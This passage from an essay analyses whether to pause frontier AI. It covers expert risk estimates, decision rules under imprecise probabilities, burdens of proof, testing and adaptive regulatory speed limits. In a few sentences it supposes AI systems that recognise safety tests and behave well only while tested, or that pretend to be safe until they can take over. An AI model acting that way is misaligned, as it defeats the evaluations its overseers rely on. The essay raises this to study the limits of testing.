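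An exact pause length is therefore robustly best only if every expert has the same favourite, which will almost never happen. It is more useful to ask whether launching now is still maximal. Take two experts at 25 and 75 percent, whose favourite waits are 2.8 and 13.2 years. Both prefer any wait of up to about six years to launching now, so launching now isn't maximal, even though they disagree about how long to wait.

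Both of these experts value a five-year wait more than launching now, one by 8 years and the other by 343. Comparing ranges would again hide this agreement. Across the two experts, launching now is worth between 350 and 1,050 years and waiting is worth between 693 and 1,058, so the ranges overlap heavily. Troffaes calls the range test interval dominance and shows that it can keep options that an expert-by-expert comparison rules out.

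### Applying the test to published estimates

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold for any wait is about 19 percent. The table applies this threshold to estimates that experts have given. Most of the individual figures come from *The Economics of p(doom)*, which took them from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of modern AI.

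| Who | Estimate | Favourite wait | Is a five-year pause better than launching now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | None | No |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | None | No |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | None to 8 months | No |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | None to 2.8 years | Only at the top of the range |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 8 months | No |
| Concerned forecasters | 25% | 2.8 years | Yes, narrowly |
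| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% | 9.4 years | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | 12.6 years | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, full speed | 75% | 13.2 years | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Over 15 years | Yes |

(The waits are what the model implies for each number. Several of these people want something different, partly because they also care about future generations.)

A panel of everyone in the table can rule out neither launching now nor waiting 15 years. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, both the median estimate and the mean of 16.2 percent fall below the threshold. On these assumptions, the typical AI researcher's estimate doesn't support a pause.

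That conclusion depends on the rate of safety progress. In Bostrom's formula, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent favours waiting only if the risk falls by at least 37 percent a year. However fast safety research goes, this person never wants to wait more than about nine months, because there is so little risk to remove. Using the actual death rate instead of Bostrom's lowers the required fall to about 13 percent a year. So a person who accepts the survey's median could support a brief pause without assuming extremely fast safety progress, but would need a different ethical view to support a pause of a decade.

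The published figures are also probably too low for this purpose, because most of them include the chance that very capable AI never arrives. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the risk into the probabilities that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over decision-making from people, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that nobody can correct goals that start out right but later go wrong. The paper uses made-up values chosen to match well-known estimates. In one scenario, all four probabilities are 50 percent, and the total risk is 19 percent. In another, AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30 percent chance of taking over, and the total is 20 percent.

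These two similar totals support different decisions, because launching AI removes any doubt about whether it arrives. The person who put every probability at 50 percent therefore faces a 37.5 percent risk from launching, which is above the 24 percent threshold for a five-year pause, and should prefer that pause. The other person's risk stays at 20 percent, below the threshold. The same correction raises the risk for the paper's version of the superforecasters from 0.38 to 1.9 percent, because the paper assumes they see only a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives. These figures are the paper's illustrations, not anybody's reported beliefs, but a correction by a factor of two or five could easily move a real expert across a threshold.

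Kokotajlo is one of the few people with figures for both a slowdown and full speed. In their summary of a podcast about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's ten-year slowdown, Rodriguez and Cox report that he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out the plan. The group's illustrative figure for full speed is 75 percent. Together, these figures imply that the plan removes four fifths of the risk, or about 15 percent of the remaining risk each year, though the comparison is loose because the 75 percent is for takeover rather than total catastrophe. In Bostrom's model, the plan would raise life expectancy from 350 years to 936.

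Someone could accept Kokotajlo's view of how well the plan works but not his view of the danger. A ten-year delay that removes four fifths of the risk is better than launching now if the risk of launching now is above about 25 percent. The concerned forecasters' estimate of that risk is almost exactly at this threshold, while the median researcher's is far below it.

### The same estimates under other models

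The thresholds so far come from one model that counts only years of life. The next table compares four of the estimates (0.38, 5, 25 and 75 percent) with thresholds from earlier models. An estimate above the threshold favours the alternative over launching now.

| Model | Alternative to launching now | Threshold | Estimates above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Never launching | 0.28% | All four |
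| Jones, AI brings only wealth | Waiting five years | 1.9% | 5%, 25% and 75% |
| Jones, AI also halves mortality | Waiting five years | 6.6% | 25% and 75% |
| Bostrom, risk falls 10% a year | Any wait | 19% | 25% and 75% |
| Jones, AI also halves mortality | Never launching | 29% | 75% |
| Bostrom, risk falls 1% a year | Any wait | 69% | 75% |
| Bostrom | Never launching | 97% | None |

The four views agree only in the top and bottom rows. With a cutoff of 0.28 percent, the estimates from nearly every surveyed group, including the superforecasters, imply rejecting immediate adoption. Among the estimates described earlier, only LeCun's and the sceptical forecasters' 0.1 percent are below the cutoff.

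This case for pausing is less robust than it looks, because it depends on the implausibly high value that the model puts on a year of life. The agreement in the bottom row depends on an equally strong assumption, that a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40. In both rows, the agreement comes from the welfare assumptions, and the evidence about AI isn't enough to produce it.

The top row doesn't support a pause of only a year or two either. It rules out launching now, but the same cutoff also rules out launching after five years if the risk is still too high. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, an expert who starts at 5 percent would have to wait at least 27 years for it to reach 0.28 percent, and one who starts at 75 percent would have to wait at least 53.

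### When experts differ on more than the risk

The two-option proof assumed that all experts share a threshold, but experts who expect different rates of safety progress have different thresholds. We can plot each expert as a point on a graph, with today's risk on one axis and the expected rate of safety progress on the other. The threshold is then a curve, and waiting is better on one side of it. Waiting is better for every expert only if all the points lie on that side.

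Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the curve. For each level of risk, it shows how quickly the risk must fall before a person would want to wait at all.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall needed, Bostrom's death rate | Yearly fall needed, actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 99.8% | 85% |
| 5% | 37% | 13% |
| 25% | 7% | 2% |
| 75% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

People who see a high risk would favour a pause even if they expected safety research to make only a little progress, while the superforecasters would favour one only if they expected that research to solve nearly the whole problem within a year.

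Higher risk and faster progress in reducing it both favour waiting. Everyone on a panel would therefore wait if a hypothetical expert with the panel's lowest risk estimate and slowest expected progress would. But the panel may agree on waiting even when this hypothetical expert would not. For example, one member might see a 5 percent risk that falls by 40 percent a year, and another a 60 percent risk that falls by 5 percent a year. Both would wait under Bostrom's assumptions. Someone who combined the 5 percent risk with the 5 percent yearly fall would launch at once, but nobody on the panel holds both of those estimates.

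One of those two members would like to wait ten weeks and the other 12 years. Both prefer any pause of up to about four and a half months to launching now, so a three-month pause would have unanimous support over no pause. It still wouldn't be robustly best, because the more worried member would prefer a longer one.

Experts will agree less often if they can also differ on other inputs, such as the discount rate and gamma. Jones's cutoff for an AI that brings only wealth drops from 35 to 1.9 percent as gamma rises from 1.01 to 3, so two people who both put the risk at 10 percent could agree about every fact and still reach opposite conclusions.

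Gamma and the discount rate are mostly values, though, and a credal set is a set of beliefs. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Levi writes that unsettled probabilities and unresolved conflicts between values can each leave a rational person with more than one permissible ranking of the options. For public policy, it seems better to treat beliefs and values separately. AI researchers have no special authority on how much an extra dollar is worth to a rich person or how much weight future generations deserve. A legislature could settle those questions, and then ask whether every expert's beliefs favour a pause given its answers. This requires less agreement than a test in which the pause must be best under every combination of belief and value that anybody holds.

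### One dissenter is enough

Experts who disagree about the size of the risk can still all favor a pause if their estimates rise enough. For example, if everyone put the risk at 25 percent or more, they would all be above Bostrom's 19 percent threshold. Higher estimates would not win over an expert who thinks a pause makes catastrophe more likely, because in that expert's view no level of risk would justify a pause.

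Suppose an expert puts the risk at 60 percent and believes that a five-year pause would raise it by a tenth, to 66 percent. In the worked example's terms, this person expects 425 years of life from the pause and 560 from launching now. If they join a panel of a hundred people who all favour the pause, it is no longer robustly best, and launching now becomes permissible again. Troffaes notes that a smaller credal set leaves fewer permissible options. Conversely, adding experts can restore options but can't remove any.

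An expert can oppose a pause without being sure it would backfire. In this example, a five-year pause either lowers the risk by 10 percent a year or leaves it a tenth higher. An expert who puts today's risk at 75 percent should support the pause unless the chance of an increase is above 73 percent. For an expert who puts the risk at 60 percent, the limit is 64 percent. At 25 percent, it is only 5 percent, because that expert barely favoured the pause to begin with. Unanimity is therefore easiest to lose among moderately worried experts, who might make up much of any real panel.

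Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, which experts could cite as reasons to oppose one. Besides secret projects and unused chips, he mentions rules that produce "safety theater", in which paperwork crowds out real work on the danger. He also worries that people will conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An economic slump during the halt might make countries more hostile to one another, and the machinery for enforcing a ban might push the world towards totalitarianism. He doesn't assign probabilities to these possibilities, so they don't show that the risk of a backfire is above 5 percent or 64 percent. But in a large group of experts, at least one would probably think it was.

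Some of his worries are about the campaign for a pause, not the pause itself. If warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them may lose credibility. An expert could therefore think a pause would be excellent and still oppose asking for one. How much this matters depends on the odds of success. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A gives its proposal, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Suppose a campaign has a 10 percent chance of success. For someone who accepts the 75 and 15 percent figures, the campaign is worthwhile as long as failure would raise the risk by less than about 4.6 percentage points. If failure did no harm, the low chance of success would reduce the expected gain but not turn it into a loss.

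Supporters can try to win over a dissenter by changing the terms of the pause instead of arguing about the danger. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and in the open. The plan addresses the objection about secret projects. Rodriguez and Cox report its claims that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. The verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

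An expert who thinks cheating would make a pause dangerous might drop that objection if persuaded that inspections can prevent it. An expert who fears a permanent ban or oppressive enforcement could become more opposed, because the same inspections make a pause easier to keep in place. If the panel includes both experts, no amount of verification makes a pause best for everyone.

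## Is agreement across all experts too much to ask?

A standard that requires unanimity often doesn't settle what to do. DiGiovanni discusses someone whose probability that a pause would lower existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Suppose that lowering the risk scores 1 point and raising it scores −1. Supporting the pause is then worth between −0.1 and 0.3 points, opposing it is worth between −0.3 and 0.1, and doing nothing is worth 0. No option beats another over the whole range, so maximality permits all three. This person's doubts are fairly mild, and a panel of real experts would disagree far more.

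### How much the extremes matter

As Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) argue in *Tough enough?*, maximality gives each member of a credal set too much power, because one favourable opinion can keep an option permissible when all the others oppose it. In DiGiovanni's example, we could delete every probability between 0.45 and 0.65, keep only the two ends, and get the same answer. The same is true of any such range, because whether all its probabilities agree depends only on the two ends. Someone who finds 0.6 far more believable than 0.45 therefore gets the same advice as someone who thinks the opposite. A person who wants to keep an option open also has an incentive to look for one plausible story in which it is the best option, without asking how likely the story is.

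The complaint can go too far, though. The ends of the range still matter, since raising the lower one from 0.45 to 0.51 would make supporting the pause the only permissible choice. The options are also incomparable for this person, rather than tied as they would be for someone at exactly 0.5. In DiGiovanni's example, about 6,000 more signatures on the 2023 open letter would break a tie, but would probably leave the lower end of this person's range below 0.5.

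A commenter on the forum post *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* points out that the dispute depends on whether a credal set contains any meaningful information besides the points on which its members agree. If it does, maximality ignores that information, and a better rule would have to use it. The commenter doubts that there is any. That doubt seems too strong for a panel of AI experts, because we usually know something about which members have studied the question longest or forecast well before, even if we can't turn it into exact weights.

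Switching to the stricter standard, E-admissibility, doesn't help much. In the three-option example, with experts at 5 and 60 percent, it would rule out only the compromise of a five-year wait. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) gives another reason to prefer maximality. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they like to know the odds. No single probability justifies both preferences, so E-admissibility rules out the combination, while maximality allows it.

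### The case for leaving the choice open

DiGiovanni defends maximality mainly by arguing that any precise weighting of the experts would be arbitrary. Even equal weights depend on what we weight equally. Suppose that a pause lowers the risk only if governments keep to it and researchers use the time well, that these two conditions are independent, and that each has a probability between 20 and 100 percent. The chance of both then lies between 4 and 100 percent, and the midpoint is 52 percent, which favours the pause. If we instead take the midpoint of each range first, which is 60 percent, the chance of both is 36 percent, which counts against the pause.

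We might instead choose the weights by intuition. DiGiovanni accepts that precise forecasts of geopolitical events have done better than chance, but doubts that this is much evidence about forecasts of unprecedented events. Moderately vague estimates of several variables can also combine into a very vague expected value. These points make a good case that no set of weights is uniquely correct, but a weaker case against choosing some reasonable weights and admitting that others would also be acceptable.

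A government still has to act, but DiGiovanni argues that expected consequences need not be the only basis for its decision. People can choose among the permitted options on other moral grounds, such as limits on what they may do to others, or they can spend more time working out how to decide. These other moral grounds also conflict over a pause. A principle against gambling with other people's lives favours waiting, while a duty to people dying of diseases that AI might cure favours launching. DiGiovanni also warns that a duty to prevent some future harm gives no guidance if acting could just as easily make the harm worse.

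Mogensen shows how permissive maximality can be. He compares a charity that distributes mosquito nets, and saves a child's life for about $4,500, with one that spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. The nets do more direct good, but saving children may also raise or lower the future population, which could change the pace of invention, the state of the environment and, very slightly, the chance of human extinction. If even tiny changes in that chance outweigh everything else, granting wishes will have the higher expected value under some credible probabilities, so maximality permits giving to either charity. Mogensen concludes only that we can't rule maximality out. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but can't defend them with a decision theory that adequately accounts for the uncertainty.

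Mogensen also doubts that maximality would require projects aimed directly at the distant future, such as reducing the risk from AI, because there is so little evidence that they work.

DiGiovanni replies that the trouble may lie in the goal. For someone who wants to avoid injury, maximality rules out wandering blindly into a road, because that is a bad choice on anyone's probabilities. But it rules out little for someone who wants to improve the whole future of the universe. The same seems true of a pause. When the goal was a long life for people alive today, experts at 25 and 75 percent both preferred a five-year wait to launching now. They would find it harder to agree if they also had to predict how a pause would affect politics in a thousand years.

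### Rules that always choose

Other rules give definite answers in the three-option example. The table shows what each compares, in expected years of life. (Regret is how much worse an option is, on one expert's view, than that expert's favourite.)

| Rule | Launch now | Wait 5 years | Wait 11 years | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst case | 560 | 802 | 873 | 11 years |
| Smallest maximum regret | 313 | 126 | 274 | 5 years |
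| Equal weights on the two experts | 945 | 1,003 | 965 | 5 years |
| Even mix of worst and best case | 945 | 1,003 | 965 | 5 years |

The worst-case rule compares options by the lowest value any expert gives them. Here the more worried expert gives every option its lowest value, so the rule amounts to following that expert. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He also notes that the rule can require people to pay to avoid free information, which is awkward when the purpose of a pause is to learn.

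Whether a worst-case rule favours caution about AI depends on who is on the panel. The dissenter described earlier thinks that waiting would raise the risk from 60 to 66 percent. If this dissenter joins the panel, the worst cases drop to 425 years for the five-year wait and 371 years for the 11-year wait, and the rule switches from favouring the longest wait to favouring an immediate launch.

Weighting experts equally assumes that they are equally credible, and it gives an advantage to whoever brings the most allies. If the optimist invites one friend with identical views, launching now wins by 1,073 years to 1,070. The newcomer who fears a backfire also makes launching now win on a panel of three, by 817 years to 810. If the panel had fifty experts at each of the original estimates, though, one such newcomer would barely change the average, and waiting five years would still win. Under the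 worst-case rule, that newcomer would switch the choice to launching now however large the panel was.

The mixed rule, which economists call the Hurwicz criterion, requires people to decide how pessimistic to be. If the worst case gets less than 34 percent of the weight, the rule selects launching now. Between 34 and 68 percent it selects waiting five years, and above 68 percent it selects waiting 11. Averaging the two experts would change the answer at the same weights, because the worst case is always one expert's figure and the best case the other's. With more experts, the two rules diverge. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the mixed rule ignores moderate opinions, so a policy gets no credit for doing well on them.

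Minimizing the largest regret is less sensitive to the new expert. The largest regret for a five-year wait rises only from 126 to 135 years, so that wait is still the best choice under this rule. A more extreme dissenter could change the result. If someone put the risk at 5 percent today and 50 percent after any wait, the five-year wait would have a regret of 708 years by their estimates, and launching now would be the best choice.

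The weakness of regret is that a new option can change the choice among the old ones. Suppose someone proposes immediately launching a more powerful system that would give people 2,000 years of life if it went well. The optimist puts its risk at 20 percent and expects 1,600 years from it, while the more worried expert puts its risk at 90 percent and expects 200. The proposal's largest regret is 673 years, so the rule rejects it. But because the optimist expects so much from it, the optimist's regret for the other options increases. The largest regret for the five-year wait rises to 396 years, while the largest for launching the original system now stays at 313, so the rule switches to launching that system now. A company that wanted to launch immediately could therefore change the decision in its favor by proposing a more reckless option.

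This trick doesn't work on maximality, which rules out an option only if another option is better on every expert's view. If somebody adds a well-run five-year pause to a list that has only a badly run one, maximality rules out the badly run pause, as it should.

### Good enough for most experts

Researchers who study "deep uncertainty" often look for policies that do reasonably well across many possible futures. Robust Decision Making, which the RAND Corporation developed, uses computer simulations to look for such policies. In a climate study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert used the method to compare taxes and subsidies across 1,611 plausible futures.

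Mogensen and Thorstad compare the approach to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. An option gets one vote for each probability distribution in the credal set that gives it a high enough expected value, and the option with the most votes wins. Similar options don't take votes from each other, as they can when only first choices count. Suppose a panel has four experts who put today's risk at 5 percent, three at 30 percent and three at 60 percent. If only first choices count, launching now wins with four votes to three for each of the two waits, although six of the ten experts would rather wait.

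If "good enough" means at least 1,000 expected years, the five-year wait wins with seven votes, and the others get four each. A threshold of 850 years would select the 11-year wait, and 1,250 would select launching now, so whoever sets the threshold can change the outcome. One extra expert can change any count by only one vote, so this rule is harder to manipulate by planting an expert than the worst-case rule is.

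Practitioners usually define "good enough" by regret. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, because then adding a new option can't change how the old ones score. They add that a catastrophe need not be much worse than the best available outcome. A runaway greenhouse effect that made Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. For AI, the threshold might be a 20 percent risk at launch. On the more worried expert's figures, only the 11-year wait meets it, with a risk of about 19 percent, compared with 35 percent after five years. But a limit on risk alone leaves out the people who die during the wait, so a second limit, on delay, would be needed.

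Counting votes also brings back the single probability it was meant to avoid if the share of votes measures how likely each opinion is to be correct. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the members of a credal set need not be rival candidates for one correct answer, but they aren't sure how many people this will persuade. They think this approach, known as satisficing, deserves more study, and note that other voting methods may be even better.

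### When every step is allowed

A rule that permits several options at once can go wrong when people choose repeatedly. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on whether it will rain. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, while Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone who takes both is sure to gain $5. Suppose that person's probability of rain runs from 10 to 80 percent. The expected value of Bet A then runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10, so maximality permits declining each. But declining both means turning down a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that, and concludes that rational people must have precise probabilities.

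Elga argues against a rule that anyone who declines Bet A must take Bet B. In his example, Sally cares only about money and may decline Bet B if it is the only bet on offer. Declining Bet A first changes neither her beliefs nor the payoffs from Bet B, so it is hard to see why she would then have to take Bet B.

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler replies that a sensible person considers what they will do next. Suppose Sally follows the worst-case rule and can predict her own behaviour. If she takes Bet A, she will take Bet B too, because the two together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone could lose money. If she declines Bet A, she will decline Bet B and end up with nothing. So she takes both. This defends imprecise probabilities against the objection, but it doesn't defend maximality. Maximality permits Sally to take or decline Bet B later, so she can't predict which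 she will do, and declining Bet A can still be permissible.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) hold that Elga's assumptions are too strong. In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) offers a rule that handles the two bets, then presents a harder puzzle for imprecise probabilities. In a comment on Grilo's (2026) forum post about Elga's paper, Michael St Jules argues that Sally should take Bet A simply because it rules out ending up with neither bet.

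A pause that a government renews every year could have the same problem. Suppose that if the government committed to five years at the start, laboratories would begin long safety projects and the risk would fall by 10 percent a year. If it renews for one year at a time, nobody starts a long project and the risk falls by only 5 percent a year. Each January, the expert who began at 60 percent prefers another year to launching immediately, and the expert who began at 5 percent prefers another year to a new five-year commitment. Neither alternative is better than renewal according to both experts, so maximality permits renewing every time.

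After five renewals, the government has followed a course worth 1,192 expected years to the optimist and 667 to the other expert. Both would have preferred a five-year commitment, worth 1,204 to the optimist and 802 to the other expert, yet no single decision broke the rule. A government that foresaw all five renewals could have ruled them out at the start, but it can't be sure what its successors will do, because the rule lets them either renew or launch.

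The obvious remedy is to compare whole plans and then stick to the chosen one. Elga's objection to this is weaker for governments than for Sally, who loses nothing by abandoning a plan. A government that abandons a five-year commitment in its second year wastes the long projects that depended on it and makes its next commitment less believable.

### Who has to prove their case?

When neither pausing nor continuing is best by every expert's estimate, a default usually decides. If a government may pause only when every expert favours it, one optimist is enough to keep training going, whereas if companies may continue only when every expert favours that, one pessimist is enough to stop them. With the experts at 5 and 60 percent, the same evidence would lead to a launch under the first rule and a wait under the second.

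Supporters of continuing can point out that governments normally need a reason to forbid something. Bostrom adds that people may accept a moratorium as a brief measure and then see it become permanent, and that pausing and continuing both carry risk.

That last argument is a good reply to anyone who treats a pause as automatically safe, but it counts equally against treating "continue" as neutral. Continuing is the status quo for companies, which are already training more capable models. For everyone else, it means a rapidly changing world and a risk of death they haven't agreed to take, whereas Bostrom's heart patient can refuse the operation. Häggström, who finds arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances, would put the burden of proof on those who want to launch.

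The companies also have most of the evidence about their own systems. Regulators ask drug makers to show that a new medicine is safe enough partly because the makers are in the best position to run the trials. They require this even though some patients die while waiting for approval. The same reasoning supports asking AI developers to show that each more capable model is safe enough, but not asking them to convince every expert, which no drug maker could do either.

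How much proof each side needs should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it. In the example, a well-run one-year pause loses about 25 of 1,330 expected years by the optimist's estimate and gains about 69 by the other expert's. The government can still launch after the year is over, but nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone. So when the alternative is a short pause with a definite end, continuing doesn't seem to deserve to be the default. An open-ended ban needs a much stronger case, because about 62 million people die in each year it lasts, and lifting it later won't bring them back.

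## What rules for pacing AI hold up when the risk stays unknown?

Every pause considered so far has a length chosen in advance. A government could instead decide what evidence would justify going ahead, and end the pause once it has that evidence. This can work better than any fixed date, even for people who can't say whether the risk is 5 or 60 percent.

In the earlier example with three launch dates, someone who thinks risks of 5 percent and 60 percent are equally likely does best to wait about five years, which gives a life expectancy of 1,003 years. That wait is five years too long if the risk is 5 percent and six years too short if it is 60 percent. Suppose a year of testing would show which figure is right. People would then launch after that year if the risk is 5 percent, with a life expectancy of 1,305 years, or wait the full 11 years if it is 60 percent, with a life expectancy of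 873 years. The average is 1,089 years, which is 86 more than with the fixed five-year wait.

All of that gain comes from basing the decision on the test results. A government that launched after one year regardless of the results would average only 967, which is worse than waiting five years without tests.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

People can learn about a technology as time passes or by using it. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being good, in which case full adoption is worth 10 points a year for ten years. Otherwise, full adoption does 30 points of harm a year. One year is enough to find out whether it is good. The table shows the expected value of three ways to begin.

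| | Adopt fully now | Adopt a tenth now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn by waiting and can't undo adoption | 20 | 66.8 | 72 |
| People learn only by use and can't undo adoption | 20 | 66.8 | 59.4 |
| People learn by waiting and can undo adoption | 74 | 72.2 | 72 |

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) sorts earlier economics papers by which of the two kinds of learning they allow. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), which is about learning by waiting, supports gradual adoption when harm is irreversible and society is still finding out how likely it is.

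Adoption is gradual because news usually arrives a little at a time. Suppose each year of research has an even chance of exposing a harmful technology. After one year without bad news, the chance of harm falls from 20 to 11 percent, then to 6 and then to 3. A use whose possible harm is ten times its benefit is worthwhile only below 9 percent, so it has to wait two years. A use whose possible harm is 30 times its benefit has to wait three. (Waiting longer still may be better, since more news could arrive.)

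Both conditions matter. If people can undo adoption, they lose little by starting at once, as the bottom row of the table shows. If time alone teaches them nothing, waiting only postpones the problem. Joshua Gans's 2025 paper on how learning about harms affects AI adoption covers learning by use, which favours earlier adoption. In the middle row, a small trial now is better than the same trial a year later.

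How far Gans's point applies to frontier AI depends on what a failed trial looks like. A trial is useful if a dangerous system first causes trouble that people survive and notice, like September's incident with the swarm of AI agents. But if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, small trials of safe and dangerous systems will both go well, and people will learn little from them.

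### Launching after enough safety tests

Bostrom adds tests to the timing model in which safety work speeds up once AGI exists and then slows down. When AGI becomes available, people consider it equally likely that the chance of a launch causing catastrophe is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Each time safety work cuts the remaining risk by another 20 percent, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, people update their estimate of the risk and either launch or keep working.

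A single test changes the estimate a lot. By the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. Under Bayes' rule, a pass lowers it to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64. After two passes it is about 13 percent. Mistakes are still common, however, and a system that started at 80 percent risk would pass both tests about 18 percent of the time.

Because tests depend on safety progress, they become rarer as progress slows. In Bostrom's first example, tests would come about 2 months, 7 months, 20 months and 6 years after AGI arrives. Bostrom notes that such tests can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Distinguishing them correctly nine times out of ten would take about 80 independent tests, and this schedule has four in six years.

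The tests still help. In the same example, people without tests should launch after 3.9 years whatever the true risk is. Bostrom finds that people with tests would wait an average of 1.4 years if the system started at 1 percent risk, 4.9 years if it started at 50 percent, and 8.9 years if it started at 99 percent. Testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent.

Tests don't always make the launch safer. If safety work in the slow third stage removes 10 percent of the risk a year instead of 5, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Tests leave people better off in all eight of Bostrom's examples, by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent, but in half of them the benefit includes an earlier launch. People who support testing in order to slow AI down may therefore not get the delay they want. Bostrom attributes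 the small gains partly to his tests being few and crude. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

The assumption that a system fails tests as often as it would cause a catastrophe is optimistic, because it supposes that researchers can safely reproduce the event they fear. A system that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them would pass far more often than it should.

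### An adaptive speed limit

In Bostrom's model, the people who run the tests also decide when to launch. In practice, a company usually knows more about its system than the government does and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what a regulator should do about such a company.

In the model, the technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody can reverse an increase in its level. The regulator and the company both learn more about which it is as the level rises and as time passes, and the company learns at least as much as the regulator. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because other people bear some of the harm or because it gets an outsized share of the gains.

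The best rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would go if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows, and makes that speed the company's maximum. It adjusts the maximum as it learns more. A company that stays below the maximum pays no tax and can go as slowly as it likes.

This rule gives the best worst-case result across everything the company might know and the range of preferences in the model. No rule can beat the regulator's own path if the company knows nothing extra. A company that knows more might slow down below the limit, but this can't make society worse off, because a company that takes harm too lightly will slow down only on news bad enough that society would want it to slow down too.

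In the example with the three ways to begin, suppose that people can learn about the technology only by using it. A regulator in charge would adopt a tenth of the technology now, so it caps first-year adoption at a tenth. A company that bears none of the harm would expect 80 points from full adoption and only 72.8 from the trial, so it would adopt fully if the cap didn't prevent it. A company that bears a little of the harm and privately knows the technology is bad would not start at all.

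Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only rule that both has the full guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it later. This addresses the previous section's problem of a government renewing a pause year after year. A regulator with an adaptive limit doesn't need to bind its successors, as long as they share its beliefs and goals.

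That proviso excludes most of the present dispute. In the model, regulator and company start with the same probability that the technology is bad and differ only in what they learn afterwards. A government that starts at 5 percent would set a much looser limit than one that starts at 60 percent, and the theorem doesn't establish which is right. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level of the limit, and who should choose it, to democratic debate. In June 2026, three months before the September incident, they wrote that the 2023 letter was premature in hindsight, because people had learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm.

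Evidence can bring two people's estimates closer even if they start far apart. Suppose both agree that a system's risk is either 5 or 60 percent, that it fails each test with that probability, and that the risk doesn't fall between tests. One gives the higher risk a 10 percent chance and the other gives it 90. A single failure raises the first person's estimate from 10 to 57 percent, while five passes lower the second person's from 90 to 11. But if the second person thinks a dangerous system would pass nine tests in ten by pretending to be safe, five passes lower their estimate only from 90 to 87 percent. Agreeing on what a test result means can therefore matter more than agreeing on the risk beforehand.

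### Promising a cap on danger and a limit on delay

People who propose pacing AI usually promise that the danger will stay below some level and that the delay won't be long enough for a rival to take the lead. Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

In his scenario, three companies may together create a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent each. Each level of capability may arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival needs about a year to catch up. Reaching AI that dominates top human experts would take 18 months at full speed, so the companies have at most 30 months to get there.

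Without any safety research, just having the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap, so research must halve the hazard 5.8 times to bring it down to the cap. At the usual 5 percent share of compute, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Giving safety research all the compute, 20 times as much, makes it only 2.74 times as fast, because extra compute helps less and less. At that speed, each halving takes 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months.

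The 17.2 months of safety research fit within the 30 months. But if research is only half as productive, it takes 34.4 months, and the regulator has to break one of the promises. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of what Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule, because even a company that did only safety research for all 30 months would not finish it.

The figures in this calculation follow from one group's judgments. Gan takes the 18-month climb, the year of lead and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The group also judges that capping risk would reduce the 75 percent to about 40. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to derive the productivity that counts as 1. If the climb takes 36 months instead of 18, the breaking point moves only from 0.57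 to 0.50.

People who think AI is less dangerous might expect the promises to be easier to keep. In Gan's own check they are not, because he tightens the cap in proportion to the risk. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, his cap is 0.0018 a month and the breaking point is still 0.57. The result changes if the cap stays at 0.0492 whoever is right about the risk. Gan doesn't study that case, but his formulas give these figures:

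| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Productivity below which no rule works | Productivity at which learning first works |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
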